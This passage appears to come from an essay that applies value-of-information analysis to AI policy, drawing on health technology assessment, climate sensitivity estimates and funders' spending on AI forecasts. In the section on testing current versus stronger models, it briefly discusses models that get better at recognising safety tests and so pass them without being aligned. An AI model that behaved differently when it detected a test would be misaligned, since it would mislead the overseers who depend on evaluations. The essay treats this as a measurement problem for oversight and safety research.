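|---|---|---|
| Approve now, with no trial | £25.0m | £25.0m |
| Approve now and run the trial | £36.2m | £32.5m |
| Withhold approval until the trial reports | £31.2m | £22.5m |

If approval would rule out the trial, the agency should withhold approval when the trial takes one year but not when it takes two. Claxton's rule therefore has an exception. The University of York's *Characterising uncertainty and value of information in health care decisions*, which describes work by Claxton and his colleagues, says that an agency may need to withhold a treatment with a positive expected net benefit if using it widely would make valuable research harder or commit money that the agency could not recover. The same reasons for delay apply to an AI system that nobody can recall.

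### Calculating the values in a realistic model

Real health models rarely have a formula as convenient as this one. They may follow thousands of simulated patients through several stages of a disease, with dozens of uncertain inputs. Analysts traditionally calculated EVPPI by nested simulation, which has two loops:

- The outer loop draws a possible value of the quantity that research would reveal.
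- The inner loop keeps that value fixed, draws the other inputs many times and runs the model each time. The analyst averages each option's net benefit and picks the best option.

The EVPPI is the best option's net benefit, averaged over the outer loop, minus the net benefit the agency would expect without the information. *Estimating Multiparameter Partial Expected Value of Perfect Information from a Probabilistic Sensitivity Analysis Sample* (Strong, Oakley and Brennan, 2013) describes a typical case with 1,000 steps in each loop and 10,000 simulated patients per step. Multiplying these gives 10 billion simulated patients, not the 100 billion stated in the paper. Shortening the inner loop biases the estimate, because an option often looks best on a noisy average by chance. In one of the paper's examples, a ten-step inner loop gave an EVPPI of £352, when the true value was £248.

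The paper's shortcut needs no inner loop. An analyst who has already run the model 10,000 times with random inputs plots each option's net benefit against the quantity of interest and fits a smooth curve through the points. The other inputs scatter the points around the curve, and the curve's height estimates the average net benefit at each value of the quantity. If *ĝ*(*d*, *φₙ*) is that height for option *d* in run *n*,

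$$\text{EVPPI} \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\max_d \hat g(d,\varphi_n)-\max_d\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\hat g(d,\varphi_n).$$

In another example, this took about one second, while nested simulation took 1.8 hours to reach similar precision. *A Review of Methods for the Analysis of the Expected Value of Information* (Heath, Manolopoulou and Baio, 2015) found that the newest regression method was the best way to calculate EVPPI efficiently.

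A value-of-information analysis can change what a trial should measure. In the first example, which compares two imaginary drugs, learning how many patients respond to each drug is worth £248 per patient. Also learning how much a response improves their quality of life raises the value to £841. A trial that already follows these patients should therefore measure their quality of life too.

*Estimating the Expected Value of Sample Information Using the Probabilistic Sensitivity Analysis Sample* (Strong, Oakley and colleagues, 2015) extends the shortcut to EVSI. For each run of the model, the analyst simulates the results a study would produce if that run's inputs were true, then fits the curve to those results instead of to the inputs. The paper estimates the value of three possible studies of an imaginary treatment.

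| Study | EVSI per patient | EVPPI of what it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Observe side effects in 60 patients | $5,580 | $6,280 |
| Ask 100 patients about quality of life after a serious event | $1,861 | $2,090 |
| Randomised trial of the treatment's effect in 400 patients | $3,035 | $3,890 |

The small observational study is worth nearly twice as much as the randomised trial, because the existing evidence on side effects is very weak and each case is expensive. Calculating each of the three values took about eight seconds, whereas nested simulation took almost five days.

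In 2020 ISPOR, the professional society for health economics, published two reports on good practice, the first for people who adopt treatments or fund research and the second for analysts (ISPOR, 2020). Rothery, Strong and Koffijberg's *Value of information analytical methods* (2020), the report for analysts, covers EVPI, EVPPI, EVSI and the expected net benefit of sampling, and recommends choosing a calculation method that suits the features of the decision.

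### How often agencies used it

The NHS tested the method early. In 2004 Claxton, Ginnelly and colleagues reported in *A pilot study on the use of decision theory and value of information analysis* that they had finished each analysis in time for the NHS's research programme to use it when setting priorities. Each analysis took about six weeks of researchers' time. In 2008 NICE's methods guide began to recommend value-of-information analysis.

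Few analysts followed the recommendation. *Use of Value of Information in UK Health Technology Assessments* (Mohiuddin, Fenwick and Payne, 2015) found that 25 of the 512 assessments published from 2004 to 2013 used the method. Those 25 were 12% of the 203 assessments that included economic modelling. Only four calculated the expected value of sample information (EVSI).

Strong and colleagues blamed this partly on the difficulty of the calculations. Their shortcut appeared in 2013, so later assessments give a rough test of that explanation. In *Use of Value of Information in the Context of the Cancer Drug Fund* (2022), Espinoza and Gauthier searched 693 assessments from 2014 to 2022 and found 30 that met their criteria, of which only two reported EVPI, EVPPI and EVSI together. The 30 make up about 4% of the total, compared with 5% in the earlier period. The two reviews may have counted differently,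 but they show no sign that faster calculation made the method more common.

Incentives are a better explanation. NICE recommends the method, but Espinoza and Gauthier point out that the Cancer Drugs Fund, which pays for promising drugs while the NHS collects more evidence, does not require it. Research funders also have an established alternative. Minelli and Baio say in *Value of Information: A Tool to Improve Research Prioritization and Reduce Waste* (2015) that funders mostly set priorities by consensus among experts and other interested parties.

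The method also requires a committee to do more than calculate. Claxton and colleagues found that the people involved had to agree early on the exact decision and settle how much weight to give poor evidence. They thought panel members would need training. *Implementation Barriers to Value of Information Analysis in Health Technology Decision Making* starts from the premise that the method is far from standard use, and examines the barriers in a real Dutch decision about which kind of breast scan to use for national screening.

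### Whether it changed any decisions

The University of York makes the strongest claims for the method's influence. It says that British research funders have used initial grants to pay for value-of-information analysis before committing to large studies, and that NICE's 2013 rules for recommending a treatment "only in research" reflect York's principles. An American institute was using the same principles to help set priorities for $3.8 billion of research. York was writing for a national assessment of research impact and had every reason to include its best examples, but it named no trial or appraisal that the method decided.

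Health agencies have adopted the idea behind value-of-information analysis more widely than the calculation itself. When a company proposes that the NHS should use its drug while collecting more data, NICE assesses whether the data could resolve the key uncertainties. Since 2022 NICE has also recommended some medical devices and software on condition that more evidence follows. Each of these assessments comes with a plan for generating that evidence, according to *Early health technology assessment* (2025). Portugal goes further in its new methods guide by asking companies to list, in a single table, the evidence that would be valuable when their contract comes up for renewal. The guide also requires quantitative analysis to identify the main uncertainties, according to *Revised methods guide for economic evaluation studies of health technologies in Portugal*.

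Asking the right question without calculating an answer is better than collecting data out of habit. One of the main sources of these data is a record of cancer patients' drug treatment, but NICE acknowledges that it has no formal guidance on how its committees should use this record when they reconsider a drug. As a result, practice has been inconsistent. An agency can't calculate the value of collecting new data until it has agreed how the data will affect its decision.

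### Which of these conditions AI policy shares

NICE had more advantages than AI policy starts with, including a clear decision, a fixed price and a recommended method, but analysts still used the method in only about one in twenty assessments.

Some AI decisions do have a named decision-maker. A charitable funder controls its own grants, and a company decides when to release its models. Under Amodei's proposed law, a government would have options much like NICE's, since it could allow a company to use a new model, block its use or extend the waiting period for more tests. But unlike the diseases NICE deals with, rivals respond to what a company or government does.

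There is no agreed price for preventing an AI catastrophe. Governments have a standard value for the lives of people alive today but not for those of future generations, and the weight given to future generations made a large difference to Jones's results. NICE's experience suggests that a government can choose a useful price without settling the philosophical question, apply it consistently and change it later. The charitable funder avoids the problem by measuring payoffs in points of risk.

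The lack of repeated decisions is harder to overcome. By the University of York's count, NICE issued 161 pieces of guidance on treatments in about five years, so its good and bad outcomes can average out. AI companies release models often enough to spread the risk of ordinary harms such as fraud across many decisions, but nobody can spread the risk of extinction this way, because there would be no later decisions to offset the loss. The charitable funder can still maximise expected value, but it cannot expect its mistakes to average out.

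The biggest difference is in the data. To calculate an EVSI, an analyst has to simulate what a study would find in each possible state of the world. Statistical theory makes this fairly easy for a trial, where the chance that 20 of 60 patients have side effects follows from the true rate. For a study of AI timelines, the analyst would need to know how often it would forecast "short" when timelines are really long. The 80% accuracy in the funder's example was an assumption, because AGI forecasters have no track record from which to estimate it. Bates brought simulation methods from health economics to AI risk, but those methods cannot provide this estimate.

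Tests of AI systems are more like medical trials. Researchers could build models with a known flaw, mix them with sound ones and count how many of the flawed models a safety test catches. This kind of experiment could estimate the test's detection rate, at least for flaws that researchers know how to create. The developer in the earlier example needed a test that detects more than 78% of harmful systems to justify waiting a full period.

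## Climate sensitivity as a comparison for learning alignment difficulty

Nobody can work out in advance how much they will learn about alignment difficulty, the way a health agency can for a trial. But climate scientists have spent more than forty years trying to determine a similar quantity, climate sensitivity. This is the eventual rise in the average surface temperature if the carbon dioxide in the air doubles from its preindustrial level and stays there. Like alignment difficulty, it affects how large a danger is and how much people should spend on avoiding it.

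### Forty years of estimates

In 1979 a committee led by the American meteorologist Jule Charney suggested that climate sensitivity was between 1.5°C and 4.5°C. Carbon Brief's *Why low-end climate sensitivity can now be ruled out* explains that the committee relied largely on the first two global climate models, which gave 2°C and 4°C. Its range runs from half a degree below the lower result to half a degree above the higher one. Later ranges come from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, and from a large 2020 review.

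| Year | Source | Likely range |
|---|---|---|
| 1979 | Charney's committee | 1.5–4.5°C |
| 2007 | IPCC | 2–4.5°C |
| 2013 | IPCC | 1.5–4.5°C |
| 2020 | Review of several lines of evidence | 2.6–4.1°C |
| 2021 | IPCC | 2.5–4°C |

In 2013 the IPCC lowered the bottom of its range for climate sensitivity and stopped giving a best estimate. Freeman, Wagner and Zeckhauser argue that both changes may well be bad news, even though they sound like good news. Suppose that damage grows with the square of the warming, and that a government gives 2°C a 25% chance, 3°C a 50% chance and 4.5°C a 25% chance. If it then changes its mind and gives 1.5°C and 4.5°C a 50% chance each, the warming it expects falls from about 3.1°C to 3.0°C, but the damage it expects rises by about 7%.

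The narrower 2021 range is just as hard to interpret. Freeman, Groom and colleagues (2025), in *Updating climate beliefs based on latest IPCC report points to increased willingness to act*, find that the new range makes policymakers less willing to act if they take the IPCC's reports at face value. Policymakers who use Bayes' rule to combine it with their earlier beliefs may become more willing, for example because they can no longer count on a sensitivity near 1.5°C.

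The review that preceded the IPCC's change, *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence* (Sherwood, Webb and colleagues, 2020), combined studies of individual climate processes, the record of warming since the nineteenth century, and evidence about climates in the distant past. A sensitivity below 2°C is hard to reconcile with any of the three. The strongest evidence against values above 4.5°C is how much the Earth cooled in the last ice age.

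Lines of evidence with independent errors are much stronger together than alone because their likelihood ratios multiply. If each of three lines made a climate sensitivity below 2°C five times less probable relative to 3°C, together they would make it 125 times less probable.

### Why learning was slow

Roe and Baker (2007), in *Why Is Climate Sensitivity So Unpredictable?*, trace the problem to feedbacks. Doubling carbon dioxide would warm the Earth by only about 1.2°C if nothing else changed. But warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat, and melting ice exposes darker ground, which absorbs more sunlight. Clouds change too. If *f* is the combined strength of these feedbacks, the total warming is

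$$\Delta T = \frac{1.2}{1-f}.$$

Raising *f* from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 0.6°C of warming, while raising it from 0.7 to 0.8 adds 2°C. An error in *f* therefore matters much more if feedbacks are strong.

It also matters which feedback scientists study. In one set of climate models that Roe and Baker use, water vapour and related effects contribute most to *f*, but most of the uncertainty comes from clouds. The standard deviation of *f* is about 0.13, and learning the contribution of water vapour exactly would reduce it only to about 0.12.

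Roe and Baker predicted that foreseeable progress on individual processes would not narrow the range of climate sensitivity much. Their formula gives the following results if *f* is normally distributed around 0.65.

| Standard deviation of *f* | Middle two-thirds of the distribution | Chance of 4.5–8°C | Chance of more than 8°C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 2.2–8.0°C | 18% | 16% |
| 0.15 | 2.4–6.0°C | 20% | 9% |
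| 0.10 | 2.7–4.8°C | 18% | 2% |
| 0.05 | 3.0–4.0°C | 5% | Almost none |

Halving the standard deviation from 0.20 to 0.10 shrinks the middle range by almost two-thirds and nearly eliminates the worst outcomes, but it doesn't change the chance of 4.5–8°C. Whether this counts as progress depends on how one measures uncertainty, which *Why is Climate sensitivity not doomed to be unpredictable?* identifies as a source of confusion in the debate about Roe and Baker's work. A government that would act differently only if warming might exceed 8°C would have learned a great deal, while one whose decision depended on the chance of 4.5–8°C would have learned almost nothing.

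Roe and Baker correctly expected the IPCC's next range to be much like the last. Eight years after publishing that range, the IPCC narrowed it, partly because of a kind of evidence that Roe and Baker had only speculated about. That evidence was the temperature of the last ice age, which reflects all the feedbacks at once, so scientists can use it to learn about their total effect without first measuring each one.

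Climate sensitivity can also be estimated from observed warming, but year-to-year variation in the weather hides the trend. Economists have simulated a planner who updates by Bayes' rule as each year's temperature comes in. On average, the planner needs more than 90 years to learn how strongly greenhouse gases warm the planet, and learning can take thousands of years if a second property of the climate is also unknown. Cutting emissions slows learning further because it weakens the warming signal. *Learning and Climate Feedbacks* (Kelly and Tan, 2013) also finds that learning is slow overall, but that the probability assigned to extreme sensitivity falls along the way, because extreme sensitivity would produce warming that stands out from the noise.

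### Learning the wrong thing

Estimates can also move away from the truth as evidence accumulates, which climate researchers call negative learning. In the early 1980s, improved chemical models led scientists to expect that emissions at the 1980 rate would eventually destroy only 2% to 4% of the ozone layer. This helped governments that preferred to wait for more research. The models generally left out reactions on the surfaces of particles, which chemists assumed were too slow to matter. Then scientists discovered the Antarctic ozone hole, which those reactions had caused.

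A simulation shows how careful updating can have this effect. The true climate sensitivity is 3°C, but an additional feedback that the scientists don't know about starts once warming passes 1°C. They see more warming than they expected, so they overestimate climate sensitivity. They still predict too little future warming, because a higher sensitivity does not have the same effect over time as the missing feedback. Their forecasts for a hundred years ahead are worse in 2080 than in 2000, despite eighty more years of data. Governments that rely on these forecasts cut emissions too little, at an average cost of $1.1 trillion in 1995 dollars. If the missing feedback cools the planet instead, governments cut emissions too much, but the average cost is only about $10 billion.

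Good's theorem does not rule out new measurements making these governments' decisions worse, because it relies on the decision-maker's own credences, and these scientists gave the true explanation a probability of zero. They would still have expected every new measurement to improve their decisions.

### What better climate knowledge is worth

In *What is the Value of Scientific Knowledge?*, Nordhaus and Popp (1997) used a model of the world economy and climate with many uncertain inputs, and estimated that resolving the uncertainty a year earlier would be worth $1 billion to $2 billion. Three-quarters of the value came from two unknowns, the damage from climate change and the cost of cutting emissions. Climate sensitivity accounted for only part of the remaining quarter, far too little to explain how much scientific attention it had received.

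Later estimates are much larger. According to Cambridge Judge Business School's *The value of climate change research* (2015), Chris Hope calculated that better information about the transient climate response could be worth $10 trillion. The transient climate response is closely related to climate sensitivity, but it measures the warming at the time carbon dioxide has doubled, while the oceans are still warming in response.

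| | What people would learn | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus and Popp | All the model's uncertain quantities, one year sooner | $1–2 billion |
| Hope | The transient climate response, more precisely | $10 trillion |
| *The value of knowledge accumulation on climate sensitivity uncertainty* | Climate sensitivity, exactly and from the start | $5.87 trillion a year |

The figures measure different things, but that explains only part of the gap. At $2 billion a year, learning the sensitivity fifty years earlier would still be worth only $100 billion. The value of knowing it also depends on the decision being made. The last figure assumes that the world must keep warming below 2°C. A government that doesn't know the sensitivity then has to cut emissions as though it were high, and knowing the true sensitivity could spare it much of that expense. With a limit of 2.5°C, the same knowledge is worth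 less than a quarter as much.

Cooke, Golub and colleagues (2016), in *Using the social cost of carbon to value earth observing systems*, valued a proposed set of more accurate climate satellites. They assume that the world carries on as usual until satellites show with 95% confidence that the temperature is rising by more than 0.2°C a decade, then switches to the best of a few prepared plans for lower emissions. The error in a measured trend is inversely proportional to the length of the record to the power of 1.5, so doubling the record cuts the error by almost two-thirds. More accurate instruments reach 95% confidence sooner. If climate sensitivity is about 4°C, the new satellites would trigger the switch in 2040. The existing satellites would trigger it that early only if the sensitivity were above 8.5°C.

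Cooke and colleagues drew 924 possible values of climate sensitivity and averaged the benefits of switching sooner. The new satellites were worth $16.7 trillion at a discount rate of 2.5% a year, $9 trillion at 3% and $1.07 trillion at 5%. Even the lowest value is more than four times the cost of an advanced observing system, which is $200 billion to $250 billion over 30 years according to slides from CMCC (2019), an Italian climate research centre. The calculation also assumes that by 2020 scientists would have found a way to greatly reduce their uncertainty about how much airborne particles cool the planet.

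Most of this value comes from the rule that nobody acts before reaching 95% confidence. At a 3% discount rate, switching to a plan that limits warming to about 2.5°C gains an average of $42.6 trillion with the existing satellites and $50.9 trillion with the new ones, which trigger the switch earlier. A government that believed these figures should probably switch immediately. The new satellites could then only help it adjust its plan, and would be worth much less than $9 trillion. Claxton made the same objection to health agencies that refuse a treatment until it passes a significance test.

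Choosing a plan after the measurement, instead of fixing one in advance, accounts for only about $0.7 trillion of the $9 trillion. Under a fixed plan, better satellites can cause a net loss. If the world is committed to the most drastic plan and the discount rate is 5%, the new satellites lose $1.2 trillion because they bring forward a switch that costs more than it saves.

### Why expected learning may not change today's policy

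Information can be worth trillions of dollars without affecting what anyone should do now. Webster (2000), in *The Curious Role of “Learning” in Climate Policy*, models a government that chooses emissions *x*₁ now and *x*₂ later, and may or may not learn how severe the damage is in between. If *C*₂ is the total cost in the later period, today's best choice is the same with or without learning whenever

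$$\frac{\partial^2 C_2}{\partial x_1\,\partial x_2}=0.$$

This condition means that emitting more today doesn't change the cost or benefit of emitting another tonne later. Today's emissions may still do damage later, but they leave the government facing the same decision. The government will make that decision better if it has learned more, and it has no reason to prepare for the decision now.

Webster found that the condition nearly holds in a large climate and economic model from MIT, so the best emissions limits today hardly depended on future learning. Earlier studies had reached similar results and gave two reasons. A few years' emissions add little to the stock already in the air, and the damage never gets bad enough to make people wish they could remove carbon already emitted. Webster warns that most models leave out potentially important links between periods. For example, cutting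 emissions now might encourage inventions that make later cuts cheaper.

In AI policy, today's decisions have a stronger effect on later options than they do in these climate models. A developer that releases a system it cannot recall has fewer choices later, and a funder that trains safety researchers now can expand its programme more cheaply if alignment turns out to be hard. The prospect of learning more about alignment should therefore affect today's decisions more than the prospect of learning about climate sensitivity does in these models.

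### A difficulty that changes while people measure it

The climate researchers were not writing about AI, so applying their experience to alignment is an inference. One difference is that climate sensitivity, for practical purposes, stays the same while scientists study it, so measurements of the last ice age remain relevant. Alignment difficulty can fall when someone invents a better training method or rise when developers adopt a new kind of system, so evidence about it can go out of date. If each new generation of AI had a 30% chance of being so different that old findings no longer applied, a finding from today would have only a 34% chance of still applying three generations later.

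AI researchers also have an advantage over climate scientists, who have one planet and cannot rerun the twentieth century. A developer can train many versions of a model, change one thing at a time and see the results within weeks. If a model misbehaves, the developer can try to correct it and record how much work that takes. This record is close to a direct measurement of alignment difficulty, and it is the most useful part of a report on the failure. A failure that persists through months of serious effort is much stronger evidence that alignment is hard than one that disappears after a few days of retraining, which may even suggest that alignment is fairly easy.

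### From current models to stronger ones

Experiments on current models are informative only to the extent that stronger models will behave similarly. In the earlier choice between technical research and governance work, the funder thought alignment was equally likely to be easy or hard, and learning which was true was worth 2.25 points of risk reduction. The funder prefers technical research unless it puts the probability of easy alignment below 41%. Suppose it can pay for a safety test on either a current model or a much stronger one, and that if alignment is hard, the problems are more visible in the stronger model.

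| | Current model | Much stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of passing if alignment is easy | 95% | 95% |
| Chance of passing if alignment is hard | 80% | 30% |
| Credence in easy alignment after a pass | 54% | 76% |
| Credence in easy alignment after a failure | 20% | 7% |
| Value of the test | 0.29 points | 1.41 points |

These probabilities are invented, but they show why the funder may learn little from a good result on a current model, since a pass is likely either way. A failure would change the funder's plans, but the chance of one is only one in eight. The test on the stronger model is worth almost five times as much, though it comes later, when the funder may have spent most of its money. If the funder could redirect only a fifth of its budget by then, the two tests would be worth about the same.

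Similarly, the concerned forecasters in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues expected that they would barely lower their risk estimates if METR found no dangerous abilities by 2030, although that question is more about abilities than alignment.

Repeating a weak test can create false confidence. If five current models pass and the funder treats the results as independent, its credence in easy alignment rises from 50% to 70%. But all five may have passed for the same reason, such as not being capable enough for the problem to appear. In that case, the five results provide only as much evidence as one, and the credence should rise only to 54%. A government that would relax a safety rule at 65% would mistakenly relax it based on the 70% estimate.

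This could become negative learning. If developers train each model until it passes their tests, while stronger models become better at recognising tests, the pass rate would rise every year and the estimates would become more precise without alignment becoming any easier. The extra feedback in the climate simulation began only after 1°C of warming, so earlier temperatures showed no sign of it. Similarly, tests on weaker models would not reveal a danger that begins only above some level of ability. Developers can reduce the first problem by keeping some tests out of training, but this does not help with the second.

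Climate scientists eventually got around a similar difficulty by studying the ice age, when the climate was very different from today's. AI researchers have no equivalent, because there is no record of an earlier AI that was far more capable than people. They can compare successive generations of models, or test whether weaker models can supervise stronger ones, but both methods require extrapolating beyond existing models. Their errors may therefore have a common cause, and multiplying their likelihood ratios, as one can with independent climate evidence, would overstate the strength of the combined evidence.

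### How much time there is to learn

Climate scientists took about four decades to substantially narrow their range for climate sensitivity. If AI replaces human researchers in 2027, as the AI Futures Project expects, alignment researchers may see only a few more generations of models before then. If AGI arrives around 2050, they will have much longer to study alignment difficulty and correct mistakes in their methods. A timelines forecast could help a funder decide whether a slow research programme on this question has time to produce useful results.

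Warning of a serious alignment problem may also come less gradually than warning of climate change. Each year's temperature adds a little evidence about the climate, though the trend is noisy. An alignment problem might cause a series of small failures, which would give people time to respond, or it might stay hidden until an AI system was powerful enough to do great harm. The ozone hole was a large surprise, but governments could still phase out the chemicals that caused it. They might not be able to correct the problem after losing control of an advanced AI.

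Waiting for near-certainty would be especially harmful in that case. In the funder's example, one failure by a current model is enough to make governance work the better choice. A funder that insisted on 95% confidence that alignment was hard would need three independent failures, even if no passes offset them. It might not see the third until the models had become too dangerous to test safely.

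## What buyers of AI forecasts paid for and did with them

Most estimates of what an AI forecast is worth depend on guessed payoffs. Funders' and companies' payments for forecasts, and their actions afterwards, are a different kind of evidence. They can show that buyers expected to gain something and, if plans changed, that the information affected their decisions.

### A prize for changing a funder's mind

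In September 2022 the Future Fund, a charity backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered up to $1.5 million for published arguments that changed its beliefs about AI. Beckstead, who announced the competition, gave the starting probabilities and described them as fair betting odds. For the competition, AGI meant AI that could do any human job for $25 an hour or less, or AI that transformed the world as much as that would.

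| | Credence | $500,000 for moving it to | $1.5 million for moving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from loss of control, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 15% | 7% or 35% | Below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI by 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | Below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI by 2100 | 60% | 30% | Not offered |

The fund thought it might be wrong to be concerned with AI, might need to focus on AI even more, or might be working on the wrong parts of the problem. Learning that any of these was true would change how it allocated hundreds of millions of dollars. It reserved the largest prizes for large changes in credence, partly because these would have clearer consequences for its work.

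The prizes were small compared with the money at stake. If an essay led the fund to redirect $200 million, a $500,000 prize would be worth paying as long as the new grants did at least 0.25% more good than the old ones. The fund would pay the largest prizes only if an argument succeeded, so it didn't have to estimate in advance how informative an essay would be, and the entrants bore the risk of failure.

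The fund did not say which grants it would make at 7% or 35%. Its thresholds marked where its thinking would change significantly, but the best set of grants may change at other points. A prize for persuasion can also reward an argument that is persuasive but wrong. As a partial check, a panel of superforecasters could recommend awards for entries that the fund had wrongly passed over.

FTX went bankrupt in November, before the fund had awarded any prizes. The fund's staff resigned, and Beckstead wrote that payment now seemed very unlikely. The fund no longer had hundreds of millions of dollars to allocate, so even perfect information about AI would have been worth nothing to it.

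### Open Philanthropy's contest

Open Philanthropy (2023), another funder of AI safety work, ran a smaller follow-up essay contest with six prizes totalling $225,000. It asked entrants almost the same questions, about whether AGI would arrive by 2043 and about the risk of catastrophe if it arrived by 2070. Judges gave two-thirds of the weight to how much an essay changed their beliefs and one-third to how well it clarified the underlying concepts.

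The judges' credences ranged from about 10% to 45% for AGI by 2043, and from about 5% to 50% for catastrophe. The Future Fund would have paid $500,000 for an argument that moved its credence to either end of the AGI range. If changes that large would alter a funder's grants, deciding which judge's credence to follow could have mattered as much to Open Philanthropy as any essay.

*Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023) reports 135 entries. The two first prizes, $50,000 each, went to an essay arguing that market prices do not reflect an expectation of advanced AI within 30 years and to one arguing that evolution provides no evidence that AI's abilities will suddenly outrun its alignment. Bates's essay on AI risk won $25,000. The largest award, $75,000, went outside the contest to the Forecasting Research Institute for its 2022 tournament,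 which Open Philanthropy considered the best recent challenge to its views on AI.

The prizes show that the judges found the work informative, but Schukraft reported no change in their credences or in Open Philanthropy's grants. The judges did not endorse every winning argument, and Schukraft could easily imagine a different panel choosing different winners. Open Philanthropy had recommended $6.3 million for the institute's future research nine months before the award, so that grant did not result from it.

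### Whether forecasting has improved any decision

*Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, a 2026 essay by a former top-ranked forecaster on the prediction site Manifold, estimates that donors in the effective altruism movement have spent nearly $100 million on forecasting and argues that this has not led to any "demonstrably better decisions." Donors to other causes can point to hens freed from cages or lives saved from malaria. The total may be too high, because the director of the Swift Centre, a forecasting consultancy, replied that the centre had never received the millions the essay attributed to it.

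Josh Rosenberg, who runs the Forecasting Research Institute, shared many of these concerns in his reply to *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*. He said the impact of forecasting research had fallen far short of what he had long hoped for. But he said his institute had informed AI companies' policies on scaling up their models, advised senior American national security officials and contributed to research at government agencies. Most of the details are confidential.

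Rosenberg's best public example comes from the 2022 tournament. Forecasters expected AI to reach the top of most existing benchmarks within a few years, and their disagreements about AI's impact did not depend much on progress on those benchmarks. Rosenberg was told that these findings helped persuade Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) to invite proposals for better benchmarks. The invitation cites the tournament, so the decision is clearly connected to a forecast, although the funder might have noticed the shortcomings of existing benchmarks anyway. Rosenberg's other public examples are mostly citations in reports and newspapers, which show that people read the forecasts but not that they acted on them.

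Another commenter pointed out that AI companies pay for some forecasts themselves and have an incentive to spend the money well. Their spending is better evidence that forecasts benefit the companies than that they benefit the public, since a developer can gain from a forecast at its rivals' expense.

A grantmaker at the charity Founders Pledge thought it too early to say whether the spending had been useful, but doubted that any important institution would respond differently to a forecast of 63% than to one of 65%. People the grantmaker had interviewed about a recent grant valued the process of forecasting more than the numbers, because it produced useful questions and exposed disagreements. Coefficient Giving granted $15.9 million through its Forecasting Fund in 2025 but has since closed the fund, so forecasting projects may now have to compete with other work for grants.

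### What evidence would settle the dispute

An independent reviewer could examine Rosenberg's confidential cases without publishing them. The reviewer would need to see what the decision-maker planned before seeing the forecast, since people can easily convince themselves afterwards that a report influenced them. The reviewer would also have to judge whether the new decision was better, because a forecast that understated the risk could lead a company to relax its safeguards.

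Researchers could also test forecasts on new decisions by asking grantmakers or officials for a provisional decision, showing them a forecast and counting how many change their minds. If none of 30 decisions changed, they could be 95% confident that forecasts change fewer than one in ten decisions of that kind. A randomised trial, in which only some teams receive forecasts, would also capture effects on the options people consider. One economist who replied to the essay is planning a trial of how forecasts affect decisions.

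Whether forecasting is worth its cost depends heavily on the share of decisions it changes. Suppose $15.9 million of forecasting informs $1 billion of spending and changes where 5% of it goes. The redirected $50 million would have to do about 32% more good to cover the cost. If the same forecasts informed $10 billion and redirected the same share, the money would have to do only about 3% more good. Rosenberg's argument that governments and charities are spending many billions on AI policy is therefore important, but evidence is still needed that forecasts redirect some of that money.

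### What decision-makers can use

The director of the Swift Centre, a former British Treasury official, thinks forecasters are answering questions that officials have not asked. *Why Forecasting Fails Decision Makers* says that senior officials often do not know which risks to look at, and that a minister's office would probably reject a briefing containing a raw percentage as too technical. Forecasts are most useful when two people in the same meeting discover that their estimates are 40 points apart. The Swift Centre sells this kind of help, so its director has a commercial interest in the argument. But Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, also wants forecasters to start with questions that policymakers care about (Harvard Kennedy School, 2026).

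Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, reviewed AGI forecasting for the American research organisation RAND. They consider growth in computing power, investment in AI and the general shift towards earlier AGI dates robust signals, but give low ratings to specific dates and forecasts of economic impact. They recommend conditional forecasts, which estimate what would happen under different policies. These would supply some of the payoffs that a value-of-information calculation needs.

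The review also recommends that governments base security measures mainly on abilities that AI has already demonstrated, and adjust labour policy as they observe effects on jobs and wages, though they need to prepare in advance to make those adjustments. It recommends supporting research and training whatever the timeline. A government that followed this advice would find good measurements of current AI more useful than a predicted date.

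Sarma and colleagues think it makes little practical difference whether AGI arrives in 2027 or 2030. This seems too strong, because they also warn that many of the preparations they recommend would not be ready under the shortest timelines. A government choosing between a one-year and a three-year programme would want to know which date was more likely.

They suggest that governments choose in advance which developments, such as AI automating more than half of AI research, should make them reconsider their plans. They advise against making the response automatic, because it is hard to judge a milestone's importance beforehand and AI has already passed many milestones without much effect on policy.

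### A threshold that Anthropic expected to cross

Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold of this kind, which a company can cross when AI helps to double the pace of progress. In a filing for its share offering on 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had met the threshold because of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than what it had observed from current ones. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares this with the company's earlier statements.

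In August, Anthropic said its leading indicators showed an acceleration of less than a factor of two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the unredacted version of the August report. The day before the November filing, Anthropic also said it did not think its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Unlike the filing, which covered the company's research as a whole, that assessment covered only one model.

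The policy applies if Anthropic comes to "observe or expect" the doubling. If only observation counted, forecasts would have been worthless for this decision because they could not have triggered the policy. Letting expectations count makes sense because benchmark results come after the research that produced them, so a company that waits for a clear trend will respond late. In October Anthropic warned investors that it might not recognise a significant acceleration until afterwards, and a week later it added that this had already happened.

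The disadvantage is that outsiders can't check the decision. METR could not disclose Anthropic's forecasts for future models, and the filing does not specify which models the company had in mind or how much acceleration it expected. Declaring that it had met a safety threshold could bring the company more scrutiny, but investors might welcome a sign of rapid progress.

It is also unclear what the declaration changed. The policy includes plans to record critical development work, search for concerning behaviour by staff and AI systems, and assess alignment more systematically. On 10 November Anthropic was still considering the implications. Twenty days later it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The timing suggests that the declaration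 and the pause are connected but does not prove it. If Anthropic would have paused anyway, the forecast behind its declaration had no value for that decision.

### Errors that mostly ran one way

Expectations can be a poor guide if forecasters keep making the same mistake. The forecasts Todd scored were mostly too low, including his own, even though he had been more optimistic about AI progress than most.

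| | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the FrontierMath benchmark (Todd) | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on the LiveCodeBench Pro coding benchmark (Todd) | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
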